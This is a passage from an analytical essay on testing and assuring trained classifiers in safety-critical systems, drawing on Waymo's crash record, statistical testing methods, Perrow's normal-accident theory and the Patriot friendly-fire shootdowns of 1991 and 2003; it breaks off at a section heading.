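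Suppose testers divide driving into 100 kinds of situation and run 100 tests on each, and a fault appears in only one kind. If that kind makes up 0.1% of ordinary driving, 10,000 random cases would include about 10 examples of it, so the chosen scenarios test it ten times as often. If it makes up 20% of driving, random cases would include about 2,000 examples and be much more likely to find the fault. Chosen scenarios can also lead developers to fix faults that hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

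According to a National Academies study for the US Air Force, users will judge an AI system against whatever it replaces. That comparison is often easier to test than an absolute limit, and Waymo's record is probably the best example. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads, a reduction of 82%. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. These are the company's own calculations, but the crash reports behind them are public.

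Injury crashes are common enough for a sample of this size to measure them well, but rarer kinds of accident may not appear in it at all. If some kind of accident had never happened in 271.3 million miles, the 3/n rule would still allow one every 90 million miles. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was covering around 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a kind of accident that had not yet happened could still happen about twice a year.

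The sample in Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where the company's recent trouble occurred. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California barred the company from state freeways from November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited recurring incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the company then suspended freeway rides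 in all its markets, and that this was the second halt in California that year.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which measures injuries on city streets, because the regulator objected to freeway behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone. But the strong overall record gave little warning of a weakness in an unusual situation. The three cars also show why copies of the same software are not independent tests. If one car misreads a closure, others that arrive in similar conditions are likely to misread it too, and missile batteries that share a classifier would have the same problem.

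None of this shows that hand-written rules would have done better. Waymo could build its record because a car can drive millions of miles in ordinary traffic at acceptable risk, but no army can test a missile battery that way.

### Ways to get more from each test

Combinatorial testing deliberately includes rare combinations of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions form 1,140 triples, each with eight possible settings, for a total of 9,120. Each test fixes all 20 conditions, so it covers 1,140 of these settings. Fewer than 70 well-chosen tests can cover them all, whereas random sampling would need billions of cases to be likely to include even one particular rare triple.

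This works if engineers have listed the right conditions, no failure needs more than three of them, and one example of a combination stands for all the others. The last assumption is reasonable when a rule tests only whether the IFF set has failed, but less so for a network that responds to exact speeds and angles. A network might classify a jet correctly at 550 metres per second and wrongly at 600, though both tests cover the same combination. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection to scenario coverage, that dividing continuous quantities into categories is partly arbitrary. They add that even complete coverage gives no estimate of risk, because it does not account for how often each scenario occurs.

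Rare-event simulation does produce an estimate of the failure probability. Its most common form, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose the simulator raises the probability of each of the three conditions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. All three then occur together in an eighth of the runs, or about 1,000 times in 8,000. If the classifier fails in 100 of those 1,000 runs, it fails a tenth of the time when all three conditions are present. Since they really occur together once in a billion cases, the estimated probability of failure from this source is 1 in 10 billion.

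The correction depends on knowing the true frequency. If jamming makes the three conditions coincide once in 4,000 cases, the estimate is 250,000 times too low, however many runs the simulator makes. The simulator also has to reproduce reality closely enough for the failures to appear. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the failure rate in simulation with the rate in a limited number of real tests. In their invented example, 500 real drives produce 17 near misses and 2,000 simulated drives produce 45, and the simulator fails their test of agreement. They warn that this check is weak when failures are rare, because a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that misses the same failures will appear to agree with it.

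Other engineers use Bayesian methods to combine test results with earlier evidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) ask the assessor to state, before testing, how confident they are that a classifier meets a very strict target. The method then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that answer.

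In the friendly-aircraft example, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the classifier is very good gives odds of 9 to 1. The worst alternative is a classifier that fails slightly more than once in 2 million cases. For 95% confidence, the odds must rise to 19 to 1, so a test run with no failures must be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely with the very good classifier as with the bad one. The bad classifier passes n tests with probability about e^(−n/2,000,000). Solving for n gives about 1.5 million tests instead of 6 million.

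An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 5.9 million tests, almost the same as under the 3/n rule, and one who starts with 95% needs no tests. The whole reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior confidence, which needs its own evidence. Salako and Muhammad suggest drawing that evidence from development records, independent checks, experience with comparable systems and structured interviews with experts.

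The saving can also disappear after one failure. If an assessor has assumed only that no classifier is perfect and then sees a false alarm, they lose all confidence under this method, and no number of later successes restores it. A very good classifier might almost never raise a false alarm, so the method pessimistically treats this one as probably not very good. Confidence can recover if the assessor had grounds to assume a minimum rate for each type of error. It can also recover if the records do not show which type of error occurred, but Salako and Muhammad warn that the missing detail can make unreliable software look safe.

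Being able to read the rules could also reduce the number of tests needed, by justifying higher prior confidence. An engineer who has checked all five invented rules can defend high prior confidence, at least in the claim that a valid IFF reply always protects an aircraft. Defending the same confidence in a network would require a proof or evidence from similar networks. A rule set with hundreds of interacting exceptions might be no easier to vouch for than a network.

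## The view that complexity lies in how a system is put together

Charles Perrow looked at the connections between components, whereas supporters and critics of trained functions both compare one kind of component with another. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's extracts from his book, quotes him as saying that interactive complexity is a characteristic of a system, "not a part or an operator". If he was right, engineers can improve or replace one part without making system accidents less likely, because failures can still interact through the same connections.

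One of his cases is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. Oil seeped from the torn tank into the adjacent pump room, where the heat thinned it. It then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had planned a connection between the cargo tank and the engine room, and a better pump or engine would not have removed that connection.

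Weapon software can produce the same kind of surprise. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. Every component worked as designed. A trained function that was better at picking the best-placed missile would also have fired the live one.

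A part that works in one system can cause an accident in another. In a draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which inherited its navigation package from Ariane 4. The new rocket flew faster, and a data conversion failed. A safety device then shut the system down, which would have been the right response before launch but destroyed the rocket in flight. The faulty code was calculating something the rocket no longer needed after takeoff.

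The draft also covers a Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War. The system's clock had a tiny rounding error that mattered against missiles, though not against slow targets. Programmers wrote a correction but failed to call it at one place in the upgraded software. After a battery had run for over 100 hours, the accumulated error made it miss a Scud missile, which killed 28 U.S. soldiers. Perrow mainly blamed management, because the battery's managers had not acted on a warning and the patch arrived a day late. But the case shows that improving a part may achieve little if one of its connections is wrong.

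### Perrow's list applied to a new classifier

Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists eight features of complex systems. Suppose engineers replace Patriot's rule-based classifier with a trained function that takes the same readings from the same tracking software and passes the same classes to the same threat-ranking program. Perrow did not apply his list to such a case, so the last column is an inference from how the two classifiers work.

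| Feature | Example in a missile battery | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Separate programs share one computer | Falls slightly |
| Common-mode connections | Several programs rely on the same track | Stays, or rises through shared training data |
| Interconnected subsystems | A wrong class passes on to threat ranking | Stays |
| Limited substitutions | Little can stand in for a faulty part | Rises slightly |
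| Feedback loops | A result affects later inputs | Stays, or rises with retraining |
| Multiple and interacting controls | One rule or setting overrides another | Falls inside the classifier, stays elsewhere |
| Indirect information | The crew sees symbols, not aircraft | Stays for the crew, rises for engineers |
| Limited understanding | Nobody can fully explain a result | Rises |

A network most clearly improves the interacting controls, because it has no speed exception that can cancel a corridor rule. But outside the classifier, the firing mode, the weapons-control status and the "hold fire" button still interact as before. Proximity may improve a little because the network's fixed running time and memory make it less likely to hold up other programs on the same computer.

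The common-mode connections remain because the tracking software still supplies data to the classifier, the threat ranking and the missile guidance. If it mixes up two aircraft, all three receive the wrong speed. The swap can also add a common-mode connection outside the battery. Engineers who train and test a network on the same simulator may not notice the simulator's mistakes, because the network will have learned them and the same mistakes in the tests will make its errors look correct.

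Retraining can also create a new feedback loop. If the army records tracks in service and uses the existing classifier to label some of them, its errors become training data for the next classifier. Hand-written rules can also repeat old mistakes, but only if an engineer writes those mistakes into the new version.

Replacing rules with a learned network makes substitution harder. A technician can switch off one faulty rule and keep the rest, but a network has no separate part that handles landing aircraft. The technician could still restore the whole old rule set if the army has kept it up to date. Engineers also get less direct information, because they lose the log of which rule fired. The crew may notice no difference, because the display shows the same symbol either way.

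Learned components probably do the most harm to engineers' understanding of the system. Perrow wrote of chemical plants and similar processes that "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why", and this describes a trained network well. The loss of understanding is large if the network replaces five readable rules, but much smaller if it replaces hundreds of exceptions that no single engineer understands.

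Learned components hardly change how tightly a weapon system is coupled. Perrow associated tight coupling with processes that cannot wait, a fixed order of steps, a single way to reach the goal and little slack. With a new classifier, an incoming missile still arrives just as fast, and the crew has no more time to think.

The swap therefore removes some interactions, makes others harder to follow, and leaves most connections unchanged. It could still make the weapon considerably safer. Perrow thought component failures were far more common than system accidents, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes reduces component failures.

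### Modular and integrated software

*Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011) contrasts modular software, whose parts meet only at defined interfaces, with integrated software, whose parts depend on one another throughout. The choice between them affects connections more than simply swapping a component does. Components inside a module may be highly interdependent, but the modules are largely independent of one another. Perrow argued that modularity reduces complexity and keeps errors from cascading.

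Integration is often cheaper and faster than modular design, because engineers do not have to design complicated interfaces or duplicate components that several functions can share. But it tightens coupling and lets errors interact unexpectedly. Engineers also have to test an integrated design as a whole, whereas they can test a modular one module by module and then test the interfaces.

Perrow's evidence came mainly from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured "propagation cost", the extent to which changing one component affects others. They compared programs with similar functions and found that changes spread less in open-source software, written by scattered volunteers, than in products from a single team in one place. After a major rewrite meant to reduce its complexity, Mozilla became more modular than a Linux system, so a single team can produce modular software if it sets out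 to. These studies measured how design changes spread, which is only indirect evidence of how failures spread during operation. Perrow also admitted that he could not prove his main claim, that Microsoft's software was to blame for many security failures.

A trained function can be part of a modular or an integrated design. In a modular missile battery, it receives a track's speed, descent, heading error and IFF reply, and returns a class. Engineers can test it without the radar, feed it deliberately false speeds, or replace it with another classifier. In an integrated battery, one network takes in raw radar signals and IFF replies and returns a launch command. The network may use details of the echo that a track record omits, and engineers don't have to decide in advance what a track should contain. But if the battery fires at a friendly jet, they have no intermediate result to show whether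 the network lost the aircraft's path, misread its type or missed its IFF reply.

The integrated network is more complex than the modular one by several of Perrow's criteria. Its functions are more interconnected, because any input may influence any output. Engineers cannot replace the tracking function alone, and they have less direct information about what went wrong. Tesla moved its driving software towards this integrated design, while Waymo kept separate modules.

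A fixed interface provides less protection than it may seem to, because it sets the format of the data but not the pattern of errors in it. Suppose engineers improve the tracking software so that it makes fewer mistakes overall but more with slow aircraft. The classifier still receives a speed in metres per second, but it may never have trained on that kind of error. If engineers train the two modules together, as Waymo does, each may come to depend on the other's particular behaviour.

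Leveson lists the conditions under which engineers can analyse a system part by part. The components must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. The system must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions two at a time. She thinks complex modern systems generally violate these conditions. Modular software probably comes closer to meeting them than integrated software does, but the tracking example doesn't meet the independence condition.

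### How much data each design needs

The same choice affects how much evidence engineers need. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who both worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, compare the two approaches for driverless cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). An end-to-end system is a single network that runs from sensors to controls. Their alternative divides the task into modules that each have a clear meaning, such as vehicle detection.

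Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin with much the same limit as the 3/n rule. Checking that a finished end-to-end system fails in no more than a fraction ε of cases takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and they expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

Modules can avoid this limit if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Let z₁ to z_T stand for T such events. If they were independent, the probability of all of them would be the product of their separate probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for some dependence with a factor c. Each event may be up to c times as likely when the earlier ones have happened as it is in general. This gives

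P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

In their example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, so the bound is about 1.3 in 10^18. Engineers can support this bound with far fewer than 10^18 tests by measuring each event separately. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, about 4.1 million tests without any of the three events would give 95% confidence in all three limits at once. A simulator running 1,000 cases a second would finish those tests in just over an hour, but it would take about 70 million years to demonstrate the same bound by testing the system only as a whole.

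This advantage depends on having parts that can make up for one another's failures. Modules make those parts easier to identify and test separately, but dividing a system into modules does not guarantee it. The formula applies when all the events must happen for an accident to occur. In a chain where the tracking software feeds the classifier, one wrong result may be enough, and the probabilities add instead of multiplying. Three such modules that each fail once in a million cases could cause an accident in up to three cases in a million.

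The formula also depends heavily on c. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a car in a dangerous position is usually close by and therefore easier to detect, so detection should fail less often when it matters most. In air defence, the enemy tries to make the most dangerous missiles the hardest to recognise. With friendly aircraft, failures can also share a cause. Jamming, in the earlier example, is what Perrow calls a common-mode connection. A blocked IFF reply made each of the other two conditions 500 times as likely, so c was 500 instead of 1.1.

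Measuring c by ordinary testing is impractical. To confirm that a second module fails no more than 1.1 times in a million when the first has failed, engineers would need about 2.7 million cases in which the first had failed. If the first fails once per million tests, they would need about 2.7 trillion tests. A modular design partly avoids this problem, because engineers can insert false readings at the interface and check whether the next module handles them correctly. They would still have to estimate how often jamming disrupts both modules at once.

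Modules also require more labelling in training, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge, because someone has to supply the right answer for each module, whereas an end-to-end system needs only the final answer. More recent theory suggests that the extra labels often, but not always, reduce the number of training examples needed. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied programs that build an answer step by step, as language models do. When the training examples include every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps, provided the kind of rule that produces a step is simple enough to learn from a finite sample. When the examples include only the final answer, the number needed can stay constant, rise in proportion to the number of steps, or grow at almost any rate in between.

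*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) even describes a case in which the final answer takes no examples to learn but the individual step takes many, because every candidate for the step leads to the same final answer. These results bear on weapons only indirectly, because they concern one rule applied repeatedly, whereas a battery's tracking and classification are different tasks. They do suggest that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua were right to limit their claim that end-to-end training needs exponentially more data to some situations.

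### Objections to Perrow's view

Critics often object that nobody can measure Perrow's categories reliably. Leveson and colleagues call his features of complexity a "laundry list". The list gives no way to weigh the features against each other, so it can't be used to judge whether fewer interacting controls make up for poorer understanding of the new classifier. They also criticise him for placing whole industries on his chart. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rated mining much lower, though it has a long record of deaths.

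One problem is that Perrow compared industries with very different hazards. A bakery may have many unexpected interactions without being able to kill hundreds of people. Designs also vary within an industry. Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers deliberately use loose coupling.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has also objected that the categories are hard to measure and that people apply them after the fact. Perrow partly conceded this in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, saying he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the accident record is not independent support for the theory.

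Comparing two designs for the same weapon avoids much of this difficulty, because the hazard stays the same and engineers can examine the connections before any accident. They could count how many programs read each track or how far a change to one program spreads. Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying systems by such design features, and they say Perrow made a substantial contribution by identifying complexity and coupling. But the counts would show only which design had more connections, and nobody has established how many fewer accidents to expect from removing one.

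Another objection is that the result depends on what counts as a part. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* describes interactive complexity in terms of how complex the interfaces between "traditional parts" are. The small network described earlier has four inputs and one output if it counts as one part, but 336 internal connections if each of its 33 units counts as a part. Supporters and critics of trained functions can therefore each choose the description that favors their view. The fairest approach is to use the same level of detail for both designs, so an engineer who counts connections between the network's units should also count those between individual rules.

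A new part can also change the structure around it. Perrow himself wrote that the jet engine is "less complex and more linear" than the piston engine. Replacing a piston engine with a jet engine eliminates many of the moving parts that could interact. A trained function might do something similar if it replaced several programs that kept overriding one another.

However, removing an interface does not necessarily remove an interaction. A network that merges tracking and classification still has to do both tasks, which can now affect each other more freely. Air traffic control became safer partly by adding boundaries. Dulac and colleagues point out that it divides the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. They say the safety of such loosely coupled systems seems to support Perrow's arguments. But they think he was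 too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups, and designers can often reduce complexity and coupling instead.

### Scharre on autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applied Perrow's theory to weapons that would choose and attack targets without human approval. He argued that such weapons would be complex and tightly coupled, so better design and testing could make accidents rarer but never rule them out.

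In Scharre's view, the danger depends less on how the software recognises targets than on how much harm a mistake can do in the system as a whole. He compared four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting algorithm: a homing missile, a munition that circles until it finds a radar, a reusable drone that needs human approval for each attack, and a reusable drone that doesn't. A homing missile that picks the wrong target causes one wrong strike, but a fully autonomous drone with the same fault could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. Because every copy of a weapon would probably have the same flaw, he also wanted armed forces to consider the damage that all the copies could do together.

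He thought complexity was an even harder problem for neural networks than for rule-based systems, because neural networks' mistakes can look completely alien to people. In one study he cites, image classifiers were over 99.6% confident that patterns resembling static were animals or other objects. But he also thought complex rule sets could become opaque to their own designers. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

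Scharre separates coding errors from failures caused by unexpected interactions. He quotes an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, a program of 300,000 lines would still contain 30 to 150 errors. Replacing most of that code with a trained network would remove many of these errors, but the network could still interact unexpectedly with the radar, the crew or the enemy.

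Scharre's main addition to Perrow's argument is the enemy. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but opponents in war try to hack a weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable habits. Their own automated systems may also react to it in ways that neither side has tested. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% within minutes. No outside authority can halt a war in the way that stock exchanges have since used automatic halts to stop such falls.

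Scharre proposed loosening the coupling by requiring a person to approve each attack whenever communications allow. He also considered whether strict organisation could prevent accidents instead. The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme, which is strong evidence that accidents in complex systems can be controlled. Scharre doubted that many armed forces could maintain such standards across all their autonomous weapons.

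Human approval does not prevent every accident. Scharre treats the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents, although soldiers were at the controls both times. One battery fired at an aircraft it had misidentified as a missile. The other fired at a false missile track, and its missile hit a nearby fighter. He argues that the soldiers' presence still mattered, because they could stop the system afterwards and prevent one mistake from turning into many.

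## What failed when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

The inquiries into the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 provide evidence of how much of the failure came from the hand-written classification rules, which a trained function could replace, and how much had other causes.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. About 60 fire units took part, up to 40 of them American. In 30 days they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and hit at least eight. In that time coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot units were assigned only to defend against ballistic missiles and to protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, not to defend against aircraft.

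That ratio makes it hard for any classifier, whether engineers write it or train it, to avoid raising mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier recognises every missile but mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 1,000. Over 41,000 flights it raises 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its alarms are false. For 99% of its alarms to be true, it could make no more than one such mistake in about 450,000 flights.

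Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. That was one for every 20,500 sorties, but 18% of the American units' 11 engagements. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, the 3/n rule requires 6 million tests without a failure.

The board found three main shortfalls. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share and match their tracks well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also warned that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes", a caveat that applies to much of what follows.

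### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, got no IFF reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

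The Ministry of Defence's published summary of the British inquiry lists eight contributory factors. The first is the set of criteria Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

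A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. They thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the IFF equipment. Some failures of that kind gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew would not have known to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

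The battery also had an IFF problem. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought these limited communications might explain the missing codes. They also left the crew with a narrow view of the airspace. With a wider view, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF set.

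The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts the time at under 10 seconds. A crew can check a track in a minute, but hardly in 10 seconds.

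The remaining factors lay outside the battery. Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries when they wrote the return routes, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

US Central Command blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation fits the evidence better, since a missing IFF reply was only one of several criteria the track had to meet.

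In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, the only evidence that the crew had interrogated the Tornado properly was their own word. He also asked how software could confuse a Tornado flying at about 0.8 times the speed of sound with a HARM flying at twice the speed of sound. He said the HARM was the only anti-radiation missile in the area. The broad criteria may partly explain the confusion, because they had to cover other missiles as well, but the published summary does not give the speed limits.

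### Whether a trained classifier would have spared the Tornado

No inquiry tested a trained classifier on either shootdown, so whether one would have helped can only be inferred from the published accounts. A classifier trained on suitable examples would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. If Postol's speeds are about right, the aircraft was flying at less than half the speed of a HARM, and a classifier that weighed speed, height and descent together would have had a good chance of telling the two apart. Correct classification would probably have been enough to prevent the launch, because the battery had no orders to engage aircraft.

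The training tracks would have had to include friendly aircraft descending towards a base near a battery without answering IFF. Mode 4 had performed so badly in exercises that such flights must have been available. But if engineers had trained the function in a simulator where friendly IFF always worked, it would have learned to treat a missing reply as almost certain proof of a hostile object, and would probably have repeated the mistake.

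Someone would also have had to choose which missiles to train the function on. A worldwide collection might include slow weapons, such as munitions that circle until they find a radar, which would move the boundary between missiles and aircraft closer to ordinary aircraft, while a collection limited to what Iraq might fire would keep it further away. Engineers could have narrowed the hand-written criteria in the same way, for instance by raising the minimum speed. The British inquiry criticised a decision about which threats to expect, and that decision comes before any choice between writing rules and training a function.

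A better classifier might have prevented the launch on 23 March, which depended on the wrong classification, but it would have left the other seven factors in place. When the new classifier made a mistake, its output would have gone to the same isolated crew, who had been trained to trust it.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked a second time before a launch. Hawley explains that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which created an unfamiliar combination of settings.

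| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

An order to make the launchers ready only prepares them in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it starts the launch if the software has already declared a target.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected it too and concluded that the missile was heading towards it; each report made the other units more confident that the threat was real.

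According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but when the interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected intercept point, it detected one of the F/A-18s and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

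The accounts differ on what the command centre ordered. The Post, reporting on the summary, said it ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the launch a deliberate decision based on wrong information. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley, but Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the second battery, left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for it. Hawley's version is probably closer to the truth, because his team read the inquiry documents in 2004 and the Post had only a summary. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not destroyed the interceptor in flight, a judgement Hawley thought was made in hindsight.

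The accounts also differ on what the radar had tracked. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in his later account the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) may reconcile the two. According to Ding, when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The F/A-18 would then have given rise to a track that did not match its actual flight.

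### A false track and a better classifier

If the track was false in this way, a trained classifier would probably have made the same mistake. Riggs's sources say that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. A classifier given the readings of a ballistic missile should classify the track as a ballistic missile, and a more accurate classifier might do so with more confidence. A trained classifier also would not have made the second battery's report independent of the first, because both batteries would have run copies of the same function. Perrow lists this kind of sharing as a common-mode connection.

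Some evidence suggests that a learned classifier might have helped. A Patriot operator can open a page of track data that shows whether an object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to Riggs, another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to a missile at about the same time. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had enough time to examine the data first, and they did not fire. If the data on the first track also contained such a clue, a classifier might have caught it when the crew had no time to look.

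Engineers could in principle have trained a function to recognise false tracks, perhaps from raw radar signals, and examples to train it on existed. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. If there were 300, only about 3% of Patriot's missile tracks were real. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. The contractor's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the tracks for practice, so a simulator would probably not have supplied training examples either.

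Under the standby procedure, one order had two meanings, and no classifier could have changed that. A classifier that rejected the false track would have prevented this launch, but the system would still have been in automatic mode with launchers waiting when the next mistaken track appeared. Standby loosened the coupling by giving people time to think, but only until someone made the launchers ready.

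The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence, a remedy that did not depend on better classification. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The day after the shootdown, according to Riggs's sources, the display at the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire on the tracks, which were probably friendly aircraft.

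### The clock at Dhahran

The rounding error that let a Scud through at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 had even less to do with classification. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the error grew. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds to predict where a missile would be next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 bits. Its calculated time therefore fell behind by about one part in a million.

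| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Error in position (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The position errors are the time errors multiplied by the missile's speed, about 2,000 metres per second. Patriot searched for the missile only within a zone around its predicted position, called the "range gate". After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half and the radar could no longer follow a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running about five times as long.

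A prediction uses the time between two radar detections, so most of the error would have cancelled if both times had contained it. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that it did not cancel because programmers had improved the conversion in only some parts of the code. Subtracting an uncorrected time from a corrected one would leave the whole error in the result.

A trained classifier would not have helped, because the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky and had no missile data to give it. Engineers would also have had no reason to replace the time conversion with a trained function, since it is simple arithmetic with a known right answer. A trained tracking program would have used times from the same clock. If its training runs had lasted only a few hours, a clock reading from the hundredth hour would have been unlike anything in its training data.

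Any number of tests could also have missed the fault if each began with a fresh start. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war. Reading the code could reveal the faulty line, and recording a long run could reveal the fault itself, which is how the Israelis noticed it. On 11 February 1991 the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. Their warning on 21 February mentioned "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

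American commanders had their own portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. In 2003, according to Riggs, none of the recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 was working, and soldiers had often complained of breakdowns and a shortage of spares. Missing recordings would be a bigger handicap for a trained function than for rules. After the Tornado was shot down, an engineer could tighten a criterion using a written description of the accident, but retraining a network would require the track itself or a simulation accurate enough to replace it.

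### Normal accidents or faulty development

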